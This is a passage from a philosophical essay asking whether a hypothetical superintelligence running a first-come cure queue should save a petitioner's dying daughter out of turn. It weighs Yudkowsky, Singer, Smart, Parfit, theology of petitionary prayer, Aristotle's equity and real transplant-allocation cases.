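Yudkowsky then asks what a far more powerful helper might do to people. Human helpers leave plenty for others to do because they cannot foresee or control very much. Even so, a child with a hundred-million-dollar trust fund may never have much reason to work. A superintelligence could weaken people in two ways. It could arrange outcomes so thoroughly that people's choices no longer affected them, or people could become so sure of its help that they stopped trying. Economists call the second danger the Samaritan's dilemma. Yudkowsky considers having the AI hide its readiness to help, rejects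 the idea, and spends most of the essay on the first danger.

Yudkowsky's example is an AI that wants someone to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her $250. In one sense she has done 99.975% of the work. But if the AI had predicted that she would earn nothing, it would have given her the whole million, so she was going to have $1,000,000 whatever she did. He compares this with an AI that gives her a flat $1,000,000 and leaves her to earn whatever she can.

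| What she earns | Top-up she receives | Total with the top-up | Total with a flat $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The top-up shrinks by a dollar for every dollar she earns below a million, like a state benefit that falls as wages rise. The flat gift doesn't shrink, so every dollar she earns makes her a dollar richer. It is 4,000 times as large as the $250, but it may interfere less with her life because what she ends up with still depends on her.

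Someone might object that she would end up with only $250 if she did nothing after the AI gave her the money. Yudkowsky answers that the AI based the size of the gift on a prediction of what she would do. The case resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor decides how much money to put in a box based on what it expects someone to choose.

Yudkowsky himself raises a harder difficulty. Suppose the AI gives her a flat million only because it has calculated that she will then have exactly $1,999,750, and would have given a different sum if it had expected her to earn less. It has constrained her as much as the top-up did, even though she receives the same money as under a real flat gift. Her freedom would then depend on how the AI reached its decision as well as on what it did. Yudkowsky accepts this, because people sometimes care about how an outcome comes about as well as the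 outcome itself. A commenter suggested the clearer test of whether working more or less would have left her with correspondingly more or less money. That test is easier to apply to a government, since people can compare how it treats different cases without knowing how it reached its decisions.

Like the theologians' worries about dependence, this gives little reason to refuse the girl. Yudkowsky says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he would not care whether he or the AI found the cure, so long as it worked. Curing the girl would not take an achievement away from her. Answering petitions would also make the outcome depend more on her father's actions, since nothing he does can change her place in a first-come queue. But it would reward him for pleading, whereas under a rule that people can understand and use, he might benefit from foresight or skill.

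### Better rules instead of miracles

Yudkowsky writes that people will try to pray to anything that resembles a god. They know that gravity affects everyone alike, so they study it and use it instead of praying to it to spare their aeroplanes. He therefore suggests that a superintelligence might help by giving people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to use, but otherwise "free of meddling gods". He offers this as a minimum that any other solution should match, and says there may be a better one.

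A commenter who liked the proposal suggested preventing the worst things, such as accidental death, illness and asteroid strikes, and leaving people to enjoy the rest. Another compared the proposal to unemployment benefit. They preferred a fixed weekly sum under published conditions to an official deciding how much each person deserved or whether the money would make them lazy.

Yudkowsky admits that existing law does badly by his standard, since nobody can know all the regulations of a modern state. He proposed a constitutional requirement that one person be able to read the whole law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. Other commenters doubted that a body of law that short could be fair. They argued that law has to deal with many different situations, and that courts and officials will have to supply any details the statutes leave out.

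The same doubt applies with more force to improved laws of nature. Gravity acts on mass, but a rule against unwanted suffering would have to depend on what people want, which is easy to talk about but extremely hard to define in physical terms. One commenter argued that such rules might be so complex that they effectively required intelligence. People would then live under an alien mind that they mistook for a law of nature. They might find it easier to predict something that seemed like a person, because people are good at understanding one another.

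Yudkowsky replied that although a judge's reasoning is far more complicated than the equations of electromagnetism, people find judges more predictable because people can reason in a similar way themselves. Another reply was that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them. A superintelligence that understood human beings could make its rules comprehensible.

These replies are better at explaining how the system could write good rules than how people could be sure it was following them. Under the rule "Whoever would die before their turn goes first", doctors can confirm that the girl qualifies. But they might expect another patient to live for a year when the system expects that patient to die within a week. If the system moves the second patient up, nobody else can tell whether it has kept to the rule. Counting only what doctors can confirm would let people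 predict how the rule will work, but the second patient would die.

### The price in lives

Her death illustrates the main objection to this approach, which is that keeping the system predictable means letting people die whom it could save. One commenter on *Free to Optimize* complained that a legal system that values consistency will repeat its mistakes forever and should not call itself a justice system. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart used the term "rule worship" for keeping to a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good.

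Sometimes keeping to a rule causes no extra deaths. If 1,200 patients a day needed a cure to survive and the system could cure only 1,000, then 200 would die every day under any rule. An exception for one petitioner would change who died, but not how many. The objection matters when an exception would save a life and everyone else could safely wait, as in the girl's case if an extra day's delay is safe for each of the 39 patients affected.

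The benefit of predictability also depends on what people have done because they relied on a rule. Suppose a man builds his house on a flood plain because the land is cheap, while his neighbour pays more for a field on higher ground. When the river rises, the man begs the system to send the water over the field instead. If it agrees, it ruins the neighbour's plan, and nobody will have much reason to pay for safe land again. The girl, by contrast, did not choose her illness, and none of the 39 patients made a sacrifice like the neighbour's in the expectation of a cure on a particular day, though some may have to rebook a day off work.

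Defenders of general rules reply that the system can save the girl and stay predictable. It can change the rule so that anyone who would otherwise die waiting goes first, which saves both children. Other patients can still plan, though less exactly. If 100 people a day from behind the patient at place 36,000 went first, she would wait until day 40. If the number varied from 50 to 150, she could expect her turn between day 38 and day 43, which is precise enough for most purposes.

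This reply removes most of the harm of the original queue, but it helps the girl only if the change comes in time. People accepted the existing rule, so the system would have to give notice of a new one and probably seek their agreement. If that took 30 days, the better rule would take effect 20 days after her death. If the system instead rewrote the rule overnight whenever a petition revealed a gap, she would live, but patients could not count on any rule lasting until their turn. Constant amendment was one of King Rex's failures. People could agree in advance on a quick procedure for emergencies, though someone would still have to decide which petitions counted as emergencies.

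The reply also fails because no rule that people can follow will deal well with every case. A boy who will go blind, but not die, before his turn gets nothing from the new rule. A clause about blindness would help him but not a girl who will lose the use of her legs. Each new clause helps someone but makes the rule harder to understand. A rule that was right about every patient might be as complicated as Leibniz's line through every point. Aristotle thought that judges should correct a law where its general wording goes wrong, because lawmakers cannot foresee everything. A superintelligence could foresee the boy's case, so leaving him out would mean letting him go blind to keep the rule short.

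The system could also cure the boy as an exception, and a single exception would upset hardly anyone's plans. Predictability is a much stronger reason not to make exceptions regularly, because patients could then no longer tell from the published rule when their turn would come. It can justify a policy of refusing petitions, but it gives the system only a weak reason to refuse the boy when helping him would make a few dozen people wait one more day.

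## The argument for helping the person who asks

People who would cure the girl point out that saving her life would make a few dozen patients wait only one more day. In their view, a child's life matters more than the patients' agreement to a queue or the convenience of a predictable one.

### The child in the pond

The philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known argument of this kind in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), written while millions of refugees from East Bengal were short of food. He argued that if he walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning, he ought to wade in and save the child, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with a child's death. His general principle is that anyone who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. A weaker version applies only when someone can prevent something very bad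 without sacrificing anything morally significant.

If the 39 patients can safely spare a day, the general principle requires the system to cure the girl. The weaker version may not, because an extra day of illness for 39 people, or a broken agreement, could be morally significant, though far less bad than a death.

Singer thought that giving to famine relief is a duty rather than an act of generosity. He quoted Thomas Aquinas's view that the rich owe their surplus to the poor. By the same reasoning, the girl has a claim to her cure, and the system would have a duty to provide it, not merely be doing her father a kindness.

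The child at place 52,000 has the same claim to help as the girl whose father asked. Singer admitted that people are more likely to help someone close by, but he denied that this shows they ought to help that person first. A father's tears, much like closeness, make one child's danger vivid while the other child remains remote. Singer's argument therefore gives the system a reason to help the girl, but no reason to help her because her father asked.

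Singer's rescuer muddies his own clothes at the pond, whereas the system would be taking days from other people in the queue. The system is more like a passer-by who grabs a stranger's coat to haul the child out. Most people would forgive him, though he would owe the stranger an explanation and perhaps a new coat. Singer's principle also leaves room for a stronger objection, because he counted "doing something that is wrong in itself" among the sacrifices that might be comparable. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to break an agreed queue can therefore accept the principle and still refuse the father, but only if they think breaking the queue is about as bad as letting a child die.

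People often resist Singer's conclusion because it requires so much of them. He accepted that, in the world as it was, people ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering, and he considered the worry that such a demanding morality would make people give up on morality altogether. A superintelligence cannot use exhaustion as an excuse, and it cannot leave the rescue to another bystander, since nobody else can cure the girl.

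### The cost of a single favour

Suppose that an extra day's wait carries a 0.1% risk of death for each of the 39 patients. The expected number of deaths among them is

39 × 0.001 = 0.039.

The favour saves one life and causes an expected 0.039 deaths, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.039 = 0.961 lives. If the system did 26 such favours, it would prevent 26 deaths and cause about one on average. The result depends on how dangerous a day's delay is.

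| Risk of death from one extra day | Expected deaths among the 39 | Expected net gain in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0039 | 0.9961 |
| 0.1% | 0.039 | 0.961 |
| 1% | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 2.6% | 1.014 | −0.014 |
| 5% | 1.95 | −0.95 |

The favour stops being worthwhile when the risk reaches 1 in 39, or about 2.6%. Few patients who could otherwise wait for weeks would face that much risk from waiting one more day.

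The system could also improve on these averages. The girl has ten days, so it could treat her on day 9 instead of today, which would delay 31 people and cut the expected deaths to 0.031. If the patient at place 12,000 is too ill to wait longer, it could instead delay someone healthier who was due on the same day. With good enough medical knowledge, it might bring the expected deaths close to zero. But each adjustment would depart further from the published list, and the people it chose to delay could ask why it had chosen them.

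Taken alone, the favour looks plainly right. But the calculation leaves out how people would react to the favour, and it changes if the system grants the same favour to everyone in the girl's position, because the delays add up.

### Keeping to a rule that gives the wrong answer

In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) argued that it is irrational to follow a rule in a case like this. Utilitarians judge right and wrong by consequences. Smart's "extreme" utilitarians judge each action separately and treat moral rules as rules of thumb. His "restricted" utilitarians use consequences to choose the rules, then generally judge actions by those rules. Philosophers now usually call these positions act and rule utilitarianism.

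Smart asked readers to imagine a nautical almanac that gives a ship's correct position 99% of the time. A navigator can get it right every time by working directly from the astronomical data, but this is slow, so he may sensibly use the almanac when he is busy. If he has done the calculation and is sure of it, he would be foolish to steer by the almanac where the two disagree. Smart thought rule worship was the same mistake.

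Smart thought that people should usually follow ordinary moral rules because they often have no time to work out the consequences, make mistakes, and favour themselves. A man considering divorce, for example, will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children. These are mostly human weaknesses. A superintelligence can calculate quickly and accurately, and it has no illness of its own to make it partial, so Smart's reasons for trusting rules apply to it much less than to a hospital administrator. But the patients have only the rules to go by. When the system departs from them, the patients can't tell a better calculation from a worse one.

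Smart acknowledged that problem, writing that an extreme utilitarian will normally give decisive importance to the way a broken promise weakens people's faith in promising. To remove this effect, he imagined a promise that nobody else knows about, made to a man dying on a desert island, to give a fortune to a jockey club. Smart argued that it would be right to give it to a hospital instead. The father's petition is harder to hide, so Smart's argument supports granting it only if the good of saving the girl would outweigh the damage to public trust.

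Smart added that if someone found out about the promise, they would be right to condemn him for breaking it, even though he had done the right thing, because condemnation discourages people from breaking other promises. Similarly, the system might be right to cure the girl and the patients right to protest, because their protest could discourage it from making less justified exceptions.

Not everyone who would keep to the queue worships rules. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Smart later acknowledged that the most attractive rivals to his theory conflict with it over justice or fairness. The other child's parents object on these grounds. They can agree that curing the girl does more good than curing nobody out of turn, and still think the system has wronged their child.

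### The people a miracle passes over

Keller (1995), in *A Moral Argument Against Miracles*, made the same complaint about God. Most people who believe in miracles think they are rare, and Keller argued that a God who intervened so rarely would be unfair. McKenzie (1999), in *Miracles are not immoral*, summarises the argument as being that God would help one person over others who may be equally needy and deserving. By this standard, it is fair to benefit one person and not another only if there is a relevant difference between them.

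Rare miracles breach this standard because serious need is common. When Michael's brain tumour disappears, many other people's tumours do not, and it is hard to believe that all of them needed or deserved help less. A believer could answer that miracles happen far more often than people suppose, but Keller thought the evidence was strongly against that.

The girl is in a similar position. If patients face a 0.1% risk of death each day, about 40 of the first 40,000 die every day, so she is very unlikely to be the only one who can't wait. If the system cured her and nobody else, it would produce the pattern that Keller objected to. It would have a better excuse than God for letting some patients die, since it has only 1,000 cures a day, but scarcity doesn't explain why it should save the ones who plead. The system can also avoid the objection by making its exceptions less rare, whereas Keller's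 believer has to accept the record of miracles as it is.

McKenzie replied that people whom God passes over may receive other benefits of equal or greater value. For anyone who dies uncured, this seems to require an afterlife, where God would have eternity to make amends. Nothing the system could do for the other child in ten days would make up for the decades lost. The reply works better for the patients whom the favour only delays. The system could, for instance, pay them for a missed day's work or relieve their pain until their turn came.

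He also argued that a miracle may serve purposes beyond the person it helps. His main example is the Christian apologists' view that miracles are evidence that should bring people to faith. A system that already cures 1,000 people a day has no such need to prove itself, but it could have other purposes. It might cure a surgeon who would save dozens of patients, or treat a well-known volunteer in public to reassure a town that feared the treatment. These reasons don't depend on God or an afterlife, but they would apply just as well to another surgeon or volunteer, and the girl's father has offered no reason like them.

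McKenzie's more ambitious reply appeals to grace, which he thought Keller's account of miracles could not accommodate. If miracles are a kind of grace, God does not wrong the people who receive none, as in Arnauld's account of mercy. This reply doesn't depend on an afterlife, but it does assume that the giver is free to give or withhold, and the superintelligence may not be. If it holds the cures on behalf of patients who agreed how to share them, it is like a charity's treasurer, who has no right to give the funds to a friend as an act of grace.

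McKenzie's other arguments are harder to apply to a superintelligence. He found Keller's picture of miracles abstract and sterile compared with the experience of charismatic Christians, who expect God to act in their worship and daily lives. The nearest equivalent in the queue would be a system that cured its admirers first, which would make the unfairness worse. McKenzie also objected that Keller's argument would make the Resurrection of Christ immoral. But Christians believe that Christ rose for everybody's sake, so the Resurrection was not a favour as defined here. It resembles a trial on one patient that makes a new treatment available to everyone.

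### The labourers in the vineyard

A parable in the Gospel of Matthew presents the case for generosity more simply. A landowner hires labourers for his vineyard at the usual daily wage, then takes on more during the day, the last at about five o'clock. In the evening he pays them all the same amount. The men who have worked since morning grumble. He tells them that he has paid what they agreed to and that he may do as he chooses with what belongs to him. He asks, "are you envious because I am generous?"

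The system could give much the same answer if it had a spare cure outside the queue. Every patient would still get what they had agreed to, on the day they expected it, so those who resented the girl's luck would be in the same position as the morning labourers. Without a spare cure, 39 people would get slightly less than they agreed to. The landowner would have found it much harder to defend himself if he had cut the morning labourers' pay to pay the latecomers more.

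The landowner was also spending his own money, which again raises the question of whether the cures belong to the system. More importantly for the other child, he paid the same wage to everyone he hired at five o'clock. Had he given a full day's pay to the one who begged for it and an hour's pay to the rest, their complaint would have been different from the morning labourers', because they would have worked just as long as the man who was paid more. The parable defends giving people more than they are owed, but it doesn't address why one latecomer should get more than another.

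### Refusing one person because others must go without

Suppose the system has only one spare cure and both children will die without it. The difficulty with refusing the girl for the sake of equality is that if the system gives the cure to neither child, it treats them equally, but both die.

In *Equality or Priority?* (1991), the philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection and aimed it at telic egalitarianism, the view that inequality is bad in itself. If some people can see and others are blind, that view implies that everyone going blind would be in one way better, although it would help nobody. Most people find that unacceptable. Letting the girl die so that she has no advantage over the other child seems unacceptable for the same reason.

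Some egalitarians accept the implication but deny that it weakens their view much. They also value people's welfare, so they can say that saving one child creates an inequality and that the system should obviously do it anyway. Larry Temkin's *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* also argues that egalitarians can resist the objection. Either way, hardly anyone who cares about equality has to favor letting both children die.

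Parfit distinguished telic egalitarianism from deontic egalitarianism, which holds that inequality is unjust. The Levelling Down Objection is not aimed at complaints about injustice. The other child's parents may not think the world would be better if the girl died too. They may only want the system to have chosen fairly, for example by drawing lots, instead of giving the cure to whichever parent pleaded. So the objection shows that the system should use the spare cure, but it doesn't show that the father's plea should decide who gets it.

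The argument is also strongest when the favour takes nothing from other people. If there is no spare cure, refusing the girl saves 39 people a day's wait, so refusal does benefit someone. Someone could still argue that 39 days of waiting matter far less than a life, as the calculation above suggests. But this reasoning depends on the size of the benefits, so it would count against the girl if a day's delay would kill two of the 39.

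Parfit proposed that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are, which he called the Priority View. On this view, the system has a reason to put the girl ahead of patients who can safely wait, because she has only ten days left, but it has the same reason to help the other child.

### Why a good power would wait for people to ask

None of these arguments has yet given the father's words any weight. The girl's illness, the 39 delays and the other child's illness would all be the same if he had stayed at home. Christians have long faced a similar puzzle about prayer, which Eleonore Stump set out in *Petitionary Prayer* (1979) as an argument in thirteen steps. In brief:

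1. A perfectly good being that can do anything makes the world better whenever it can, and never makes it worse.
2. What someone requests would make the world either better or worse.
3. If it would make the world worse, God will refuse, however hard they beg.
4. If it would make the world better, God will provide it even if nobody asks.
5. So asking changes nothing.

The system is not omnipotent, but much of the argument still applies. If moving the girl up is right, the system should have done it before her father asked.

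Stump rejected the argument because she thought a good God could have a reason to wait until people ask. On her account, God wants friendship with people, and such an unequal friendship can easily go wrong. The weaker friend may lose all sense of their own wishes and become a lackey, or may become spoiled and tyrannical. Asking guards against both dangers, because people who ask acknowledge that they need help, and they keep some control over their lives if God waits for them to ask.

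Stump compared this to a teacher who notices that a student is putting off a paper. If the student asks for help planning it, the teacher can give it without difficulty. If the teacher calls the student at home with a schedule, the student may fairly reply, "Who asked you?" The comparison shows why requests matter for some kinds of help, but nobody would think it meddling to cure a dying child whose family wants her to live. Stump also assumed that the teacher would be "willing to do as much for any other student", so the student in her example gets no special treatment by asking.

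Stump saw that her account had trouble with people who cannot ask. She imagined a father with one healthy child, who often asks him for things, and another whose disabilities are so severe that the child does not know he has a father. If the father waits for requests, he does less for the child who needs him more. If he gives that child everything unasked, he seems to undermine his reason for expecting the other to ask. Stump concluded that a good father would meet the disabled child's needs anyway, and would make it one of his first concerns to enable the child to ask. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence would help infants and unconscious patients without waiting for a request.

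Others think the value of prayer lies in how it benefits the people who pray. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Michael Murray and Kurt Meyers that having to ask reminds people that good things come from God and keeps them from believing they are self-sufficient. God may be right to want this, but a superintelligence that withheld cures so that people would remember who supplied them would act like Pettit's master, who is kind but keeps his slave dependent.

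Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder favour Swinburne's answer, that prayer makes people more responsible for themselves and for one another. They borrow an objection from David Basinger, who contrasts basic goods such as life, food and freedom from severe pain with extras such as toys and sunny days. A parent may wait for a child to ask for a toy, but waiting for the child to ask for food would be monstrous. The Howard-Snyders agree that God could not let people starve merely to give prayer a purpose, but they reply that God may have some other reason for allowing the suffering, even one that nobody can understand. If so, they argue, relieving the suffering only when someone asks need not be monstrous.

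The system cannot cure everyone at once, which is a reason of this kind that anyone can understand. Scarcity explains why some patients must wait, but not why the girl should die when the people ahead of her could safely wait another day. Patients would have little cause to accept a hidden reason from an authority that is supposed to answer to them.

### Whether a plea can tip the balance

A request might also create a new reason to help. The Howard-Snyders imagine a man who looks up from his work and sees his neighbour waiting at the kerb with a suitcase, obviously late. He has as much reason to go on working as to offer a lift. Then the neighbour rings the bell and asks for one. The man has learned nothing new, yet it now seems wrong to refuse. The philosopher Geoffrey Cupit's explanation is that someone who makes a request trusts the other person to care, and makes herself vulnerable to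 humiliation if he does not.

Davison (2011), in *On the Puzzle of Petitionary Prayer*, doubted that such reasons would count for much with God. If a small child asks a scientist to do something entertaining with a powerful machine instead of finishing an important experiment, the scientist should be kind to the child but carry on, because the scientist already knows what is best and too much is at stake. The father is asking for something far more serious than entertainment, but the system likewise knows how ill every patient is without hearing from him. Cupit's account gives it a good reason to answer him honestly and explain its decision, but only a slight reason to decide in his favour.

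How much a slight reason matters depends on how close the decision is. Pickup (2018), in *Answer to Our Prayers*, makes the point with a little algebra. Let *m* be the value of what someone asks for, *v* the value of its not happening, and *n* whatever value the asking adds. If God always does what is better, the request makes a difference only when

*m* ≤ *v* and *m* + *n* > *v*.

These are measured in lives, and *v* is zero if the system leaves the queue alone. If a day's delay carries a 0.1% risk, *m* is 0.961, and the system should cure the girl whether or not anyone asks. At a risk of 2.6%, *m* is −0.014, so curing her would, on average, lose slightly more lives than it saved. If her father's plea were worth 0.02 of a life, the total would rise to 0.006, and the system should grant his request, accepting a small expected loss of life in order to answer him.

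Pickup found this result badly at odds with how people pray. They pray hardest when a great deal is at stake, which is when a small bonus for asking is least likely to change the outcome. In the queue, a plea would be most likely to matter when two patients had equal needs. It would then decide which of the two children got the only spare cure, and the other child's parents would find that choice the hardest to forgive.

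His own solution is to deny that God always picks the better outcome, because some outcomes cannot be ranked. Suppose the system could restore either one patient's sight or another's hearing, and neither would be the greater good. It might reasonably help the patient who asked, and the world would be no worse. But the other patient would still go without help because they had not asked.

### People who do not ask

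If the system helped only those who asked, it would favour people who knew they could ask and were bold enough to try. A lawyer's son would have a better chance than an orphan, and people who had never heard of a successful petition or could not put their case into words would be less likely to get help. The system would also pass over people who waited their turn because they thought it wrong to seek an advantage over their neighbours.

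How someone asks might matter too. The Howard-Snyders note that in most theistic traditions, God is more likely to grant prayers that are sincere, ardent, detailed and persistent, and more likely to listen to the virtuous. They use this to show that praying can take real effort, and so can make people responsible for the result. A system that worked the same way would favor parents who have the time and confidence to keep pleading.

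Davison pointed out that if people deserve some credit when God answers their prayers, they may also deserve blame for failing to pray or for praying badly. The thought of this can cause great anxiety. The mother of the child at place 52,000 might learn after the funeral that the system cured a girl because her father begged. The mother had assumed that begging was useless, as the published rules implied. She would have good reason to be angry with the system, and she would probably blame herself as well.

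She could also learn more easily than a believer can whether asking works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some early studies linked prayer to patients' recovery and more recent ones did not, but critics doubt that such studies can settle anything. Researchers cannot stop relatives from praying for the patients in the comparison group, and God might choose to help those patients anyway. With a public record of petitions and cures, anyone could compare petitioners with equally ill patients who had not asked. If the petitioners were consistently cured more often, the system would find it hard to explain the difference without admitting that asking helped.

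Requests still have one use, which is to show what people want. A superintelligence should know this, because some patients may not want a cure, or may prefer to let someone else go first. But it does not have to wait for a petition to find out. It could ask every patient who would otherwise die before their turn, or a guardian if the patient could not answer. An orphan would then hear from it on the same day as a lawyer's son, and the girl's father would not have to beg.

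## The argument for exceptions open to everyone in the same position

If the system asked every patient who would otherwise die waiting, its reason for acting would apply to many more people than the girl. The fourth position allows the system to depart from the queue only if it states its reason and does the same for everyone to whom that reason applies. The father could then win an exception for the girl only if everyone in the same position received it too.

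### Correcting a rule where it goes wrong

Aristotle defended exceptions of this kind, which he called equity, in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. People praise equity even though it departs from the law, and he wanted to explain how departing from a just law could be just. He argued that laws have to be general, but on some subjects no general rule is always correct. Lawmakers therefore write rules that are right in most cases, knowing they will sometimes be wrong. When such a case comes up, a judge should supply "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present". Aristotle concluded that equity is a kind of justice, better than the letter of the law but not better than justice itself.

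Aristotle compared an equitable decision to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of each stone. The comparison also suggests why people might worry about equity, since a ruler that bends to fit any stone can't be used to tell whether a stone is crooked. Aristotle's test limits the bending by requiring the judge to ask what the lawmaker would have said, not what the judge would prefer.

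In the queue, the lawmakers are the patients who agreed to "first come, first served". If none of them thought about people who would die waiting, they left a gap in the rule, and they would probably want the system to fill it. But if they discussed an exception for the dying and rejected it because they did not trust anyone to judge who was dying, a system that moved the girl up would be overruling them.

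Aristotle also described the equitable person as someone who tends to take less than their share even when the law is on their side. The 39 patients whom the girl's cure would delay could do the same. If a man insists on being cured on day 12 when a child's life depends on his waiting until day 13, he is within his rights but is being a stickler. That doesn't entitle the system to take the day from him, but it weakens his complaint if the system does.

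### Whether an exception changes the rule

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Exceptions* (1991) that adding an exception to a rule changes the rule. "First come, first served, unless someone would die waiting" is a different rule from "first come, first served". This supports the fourth position, because a system that makes an exception must be able to state its new rule. If the new rule makes an exception for anyone who would die waiting, it covers the child at place 52,000 as well as the girl. If it makes an exception for anyone whose father begs, the system would have to publish and defend that rule.

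Schauer thought officials should depart from a rule's wording only when following it would produce an absurd result. If a rule gave way whenever that would serve its purpose better, it would have no force, since people could consult the purpose directly. Letting a child die so that 39 people can each be cured a day sooner probably counts as absurd. It is less clear that denying someone a small improvement in comfort ever would.

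Finkelstein (2000), in *When the Rule Swallows the Exception*, objects that Schauer's definition of exceptions leaves no real ones. Her example is a sign that reads "Do not enter unless authorized personnel". If a doctor runs in because someone is having a heart attack, the sign still applies unchanged to the next visitor. For Finkelstein, a real exception stands outside the rule and overrides it without changing it.

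The disagreement makes little difference to the other child. If Finkelstein is right, the girl's danger outweighs the queue without changing it, and so does the other child's, just as a second doctor could follow the first through the door. The disagreement matters more for timing, because a system that changes the rule may have to give notice first, while the doctor can go in at once and explain afterwards.

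A published exception can also make the rest of a rule clearer. In *The Exception Proves the Rule*, Holton recalls the legal maxim that people can infer a rule from its exceptions. If a sign permits parking on Sundays, drivers can infer that they may not park there on other days. Likewise, if the system announces an exception for the dying, everyone else can expect to wait their turn. If it moved one girl up without giving a reason, they would not know what to expect.

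### One petition and 3,000 deaths

Suppose 4,000 of the first 40,000 patients, including the girl, have ten days to live and are spread evenly through the queue. In ten days the system cures the first 10,000 people, including 1,000 of the dying, and the other 3,000 die waiting.

If the system treats the dying first, it cures all 4,000 in four days. The remaining 36,000 patients keep their order. Those at the front wait four days longer, while those near place 40,000 wait hardly any longer, because most of the people who go first were ahead of them anyway. The average delay is two days. If each day carries a 0.1% risk of death, the expected number of deaths from the delay is

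36,000 × 2 × 0.001 = 72.

| What the system does | Deaths among the 4,000 | Expected deaths from delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the queue | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Cures only the girl out of turn | 2,999 | 0.039 | about 2,999 |
| Treats all the dying first | 0 | 72 | 72 |

The new rule also adds less waiting for other patients per life saved. Curing the girl adds a total of 39 days to their waits. The rule adds 72,000 days and saves 3,000 people, or 24 days per person, because most of the people it saves are nearer the front than she is. The system could do better still by curing 400 of the dying each day for ten days. That would cut the average delay to about 1.7 days and the expected deaths to 60, but some patients would not be cured until their last day.

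These figures assume that every patient has a fixed date. If the queue closed up whenever someone died, the 3,000 deaths would bring later patients forward, and they would lose that gain under the new rule. Compared with that queue, the average delay from treating the dying first in four days is just over three days, and the expected deaths rise to about 113. The rule still saves far more people than it kills. Patients also seem to have little reason to complain about losing an earlier cure that they would have had only because others died.

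The same figures can be used to apply Aristotle's test. Someone who did not yet know their illness or their place in the queue would have a 7.5% chance of being among the 3,000 who die under the queue. Under the new rule, their chance of dying because of the delay would be about 0.2%, so nearly everyone in that position would choose the new rule.

The father's petition has therefore exposed a rule that is killing 3,000 people. A favour would save only his daughter and leave the rule in place. A superintelligence should have seen this and proposed changing the rule before he asked. His petition is still useful because it may be how everyone else learns that the system has been applying a bad rule.

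### How one child's exception became a policy

A similar case arose in 2013, when Sarah Murnaghan, a ten-year-old with cystic fibrosis, was dying in a Philadelphia hospital while she waited for new lungs. Since 2005 the US transplant network had ranked patients aged 12 and over by a score that combined their risk of dying on the list with their prospects after surgery. Younger children remained under a separate priority system (Melicoff, Moreno McNeill and Benden, 2026, *Future prospects of pediatric lung transplantation*). Lungs from adult donors went to adolescents and adults in the area before a child under 12 could have them, even if the child was sicker, and few lungs from child donors became available.

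Sarah's parents campaigned in public and appealed to Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary. Sebelius declined to intervene and told Congress that other children in the same hospital were just as ill. In June a federal judge ordered Sebelius to have the age rule suspended for Sarah, and soon made a similar order for an eleven-year-old boy there. At that point, the children who had been helped were the two whose families had sued.

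Within days, the network's executive committee turned the exception into a general procedure. It kept the age rule, but allowed any hospital to ask a national review board to treat a child under 12 as an adolescent. Sarah received adult lungs that June, and when they failed, surgeons gave her a second pair three days later. She went home that summer. The network made the procedure permanent in 2014.

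The committee came close to what the fourth position recommends, but a hospital still had to make a request, so a child's chances depended partly on whether her doctors knew about the procedure and thought it worth trying. The case also shows that the person an exception helps is much easier to see than the people it harms. Sarah received two pairs of lungs that might have gone to others on the list. The public never learned who those people were, but a superintelligence would know.

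In March 2023 the network adopted a new score that gives 20 extra points to anyone who joins the waiting list before turning 18. It also stopped offering lungs from young donors to children first. Although the new rule is general, published and well reasoned, Melicoff and colleagues report that children's access to lungs has changed little since then, while adults' access has improved. They found no significant change in deaths among waiting children in the first 18 months.

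### Who is in the same position

Anyone who writes an exception for "everyone in the same position" has to decide where that position ends, and much can depend on the decision. In American kidney allocation, a patient who joins the waiting list before turning 18 gets a child's priority and keeps it until they receive a transplant or leave the list. Engen and Barletta (2026), in *Reconsidering Age Boundaries in Kidney Transplant Allocation*, report that someone who joins at 17 has a 49.6% chance of receiving a kidney from a deceased donor within three years, compared with 21.6% for someone who joins at 18, who may be only a day older.

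It is harshest on people who started dialysis as children but joined the list as adults. One study that Engen and Barletta cite found 2,417 such patients between 2001 and 2022. They spent a median of 1,075 days on dialysis, compared with 263 for children on dialysis who had priority. They were not always responsible for joining late. Another study found that children at for-profit dialysis centres were 21% less likely to get onto the list than children at non-profit ones.

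Engen and Barletta examine an alternative that would give babies the most priority and reduce priority gradually with age, to none at 25. India already uses a version with steps, giving three extra points to children under six, two to those aged 6 to 11 and one to those aged 12 to 17. A gradual scale would avoid a sudden drop in priority at any one age. It would also favour the youngest children, whom dialysis harms most and whose transplants last longest.

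There are good arguments for the strict limit too. Families can understand it, anyone can verify a date of birth, and hospitals have little room for favouritism. Under a sliding scale, hospitals could gain by registering children years before they needed a kidney, which would help families with good access to doctors and hurt children whose kidneys fail suddenly. Giving young adults more priority would also shift kidneys from older people to the age group most likely to lose a transplant, and might breach American law on age discrimination. Engen and Barletta conclude that either system would need further policies to offset its unfairness.

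An exception for patients who would die before their turn in the queue is based directly on the harm it is meant to prevent, whereas being under 18 is only a rough sign of the vulnerability that justifies priority. If the rule were "patients with ten days to live go first", a boy at place 45,000 with eleven days to live would die waiting, but "whoever would die before their turn goes first" includes him. However, people can check a birthday far more easily than a prognosis, so they would have to take more on trust under the fairer rule.

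Even a good line depends on how broadly the system describes its reason for an exception. The boy who will go blind before his turn is in the girl's position if the reason is that she would suffer harm that no later cure could undo, but not if the reason is that she would die. The fourth position requires the system to treat like cases alike, but it does not specify which of these descriptions to use.

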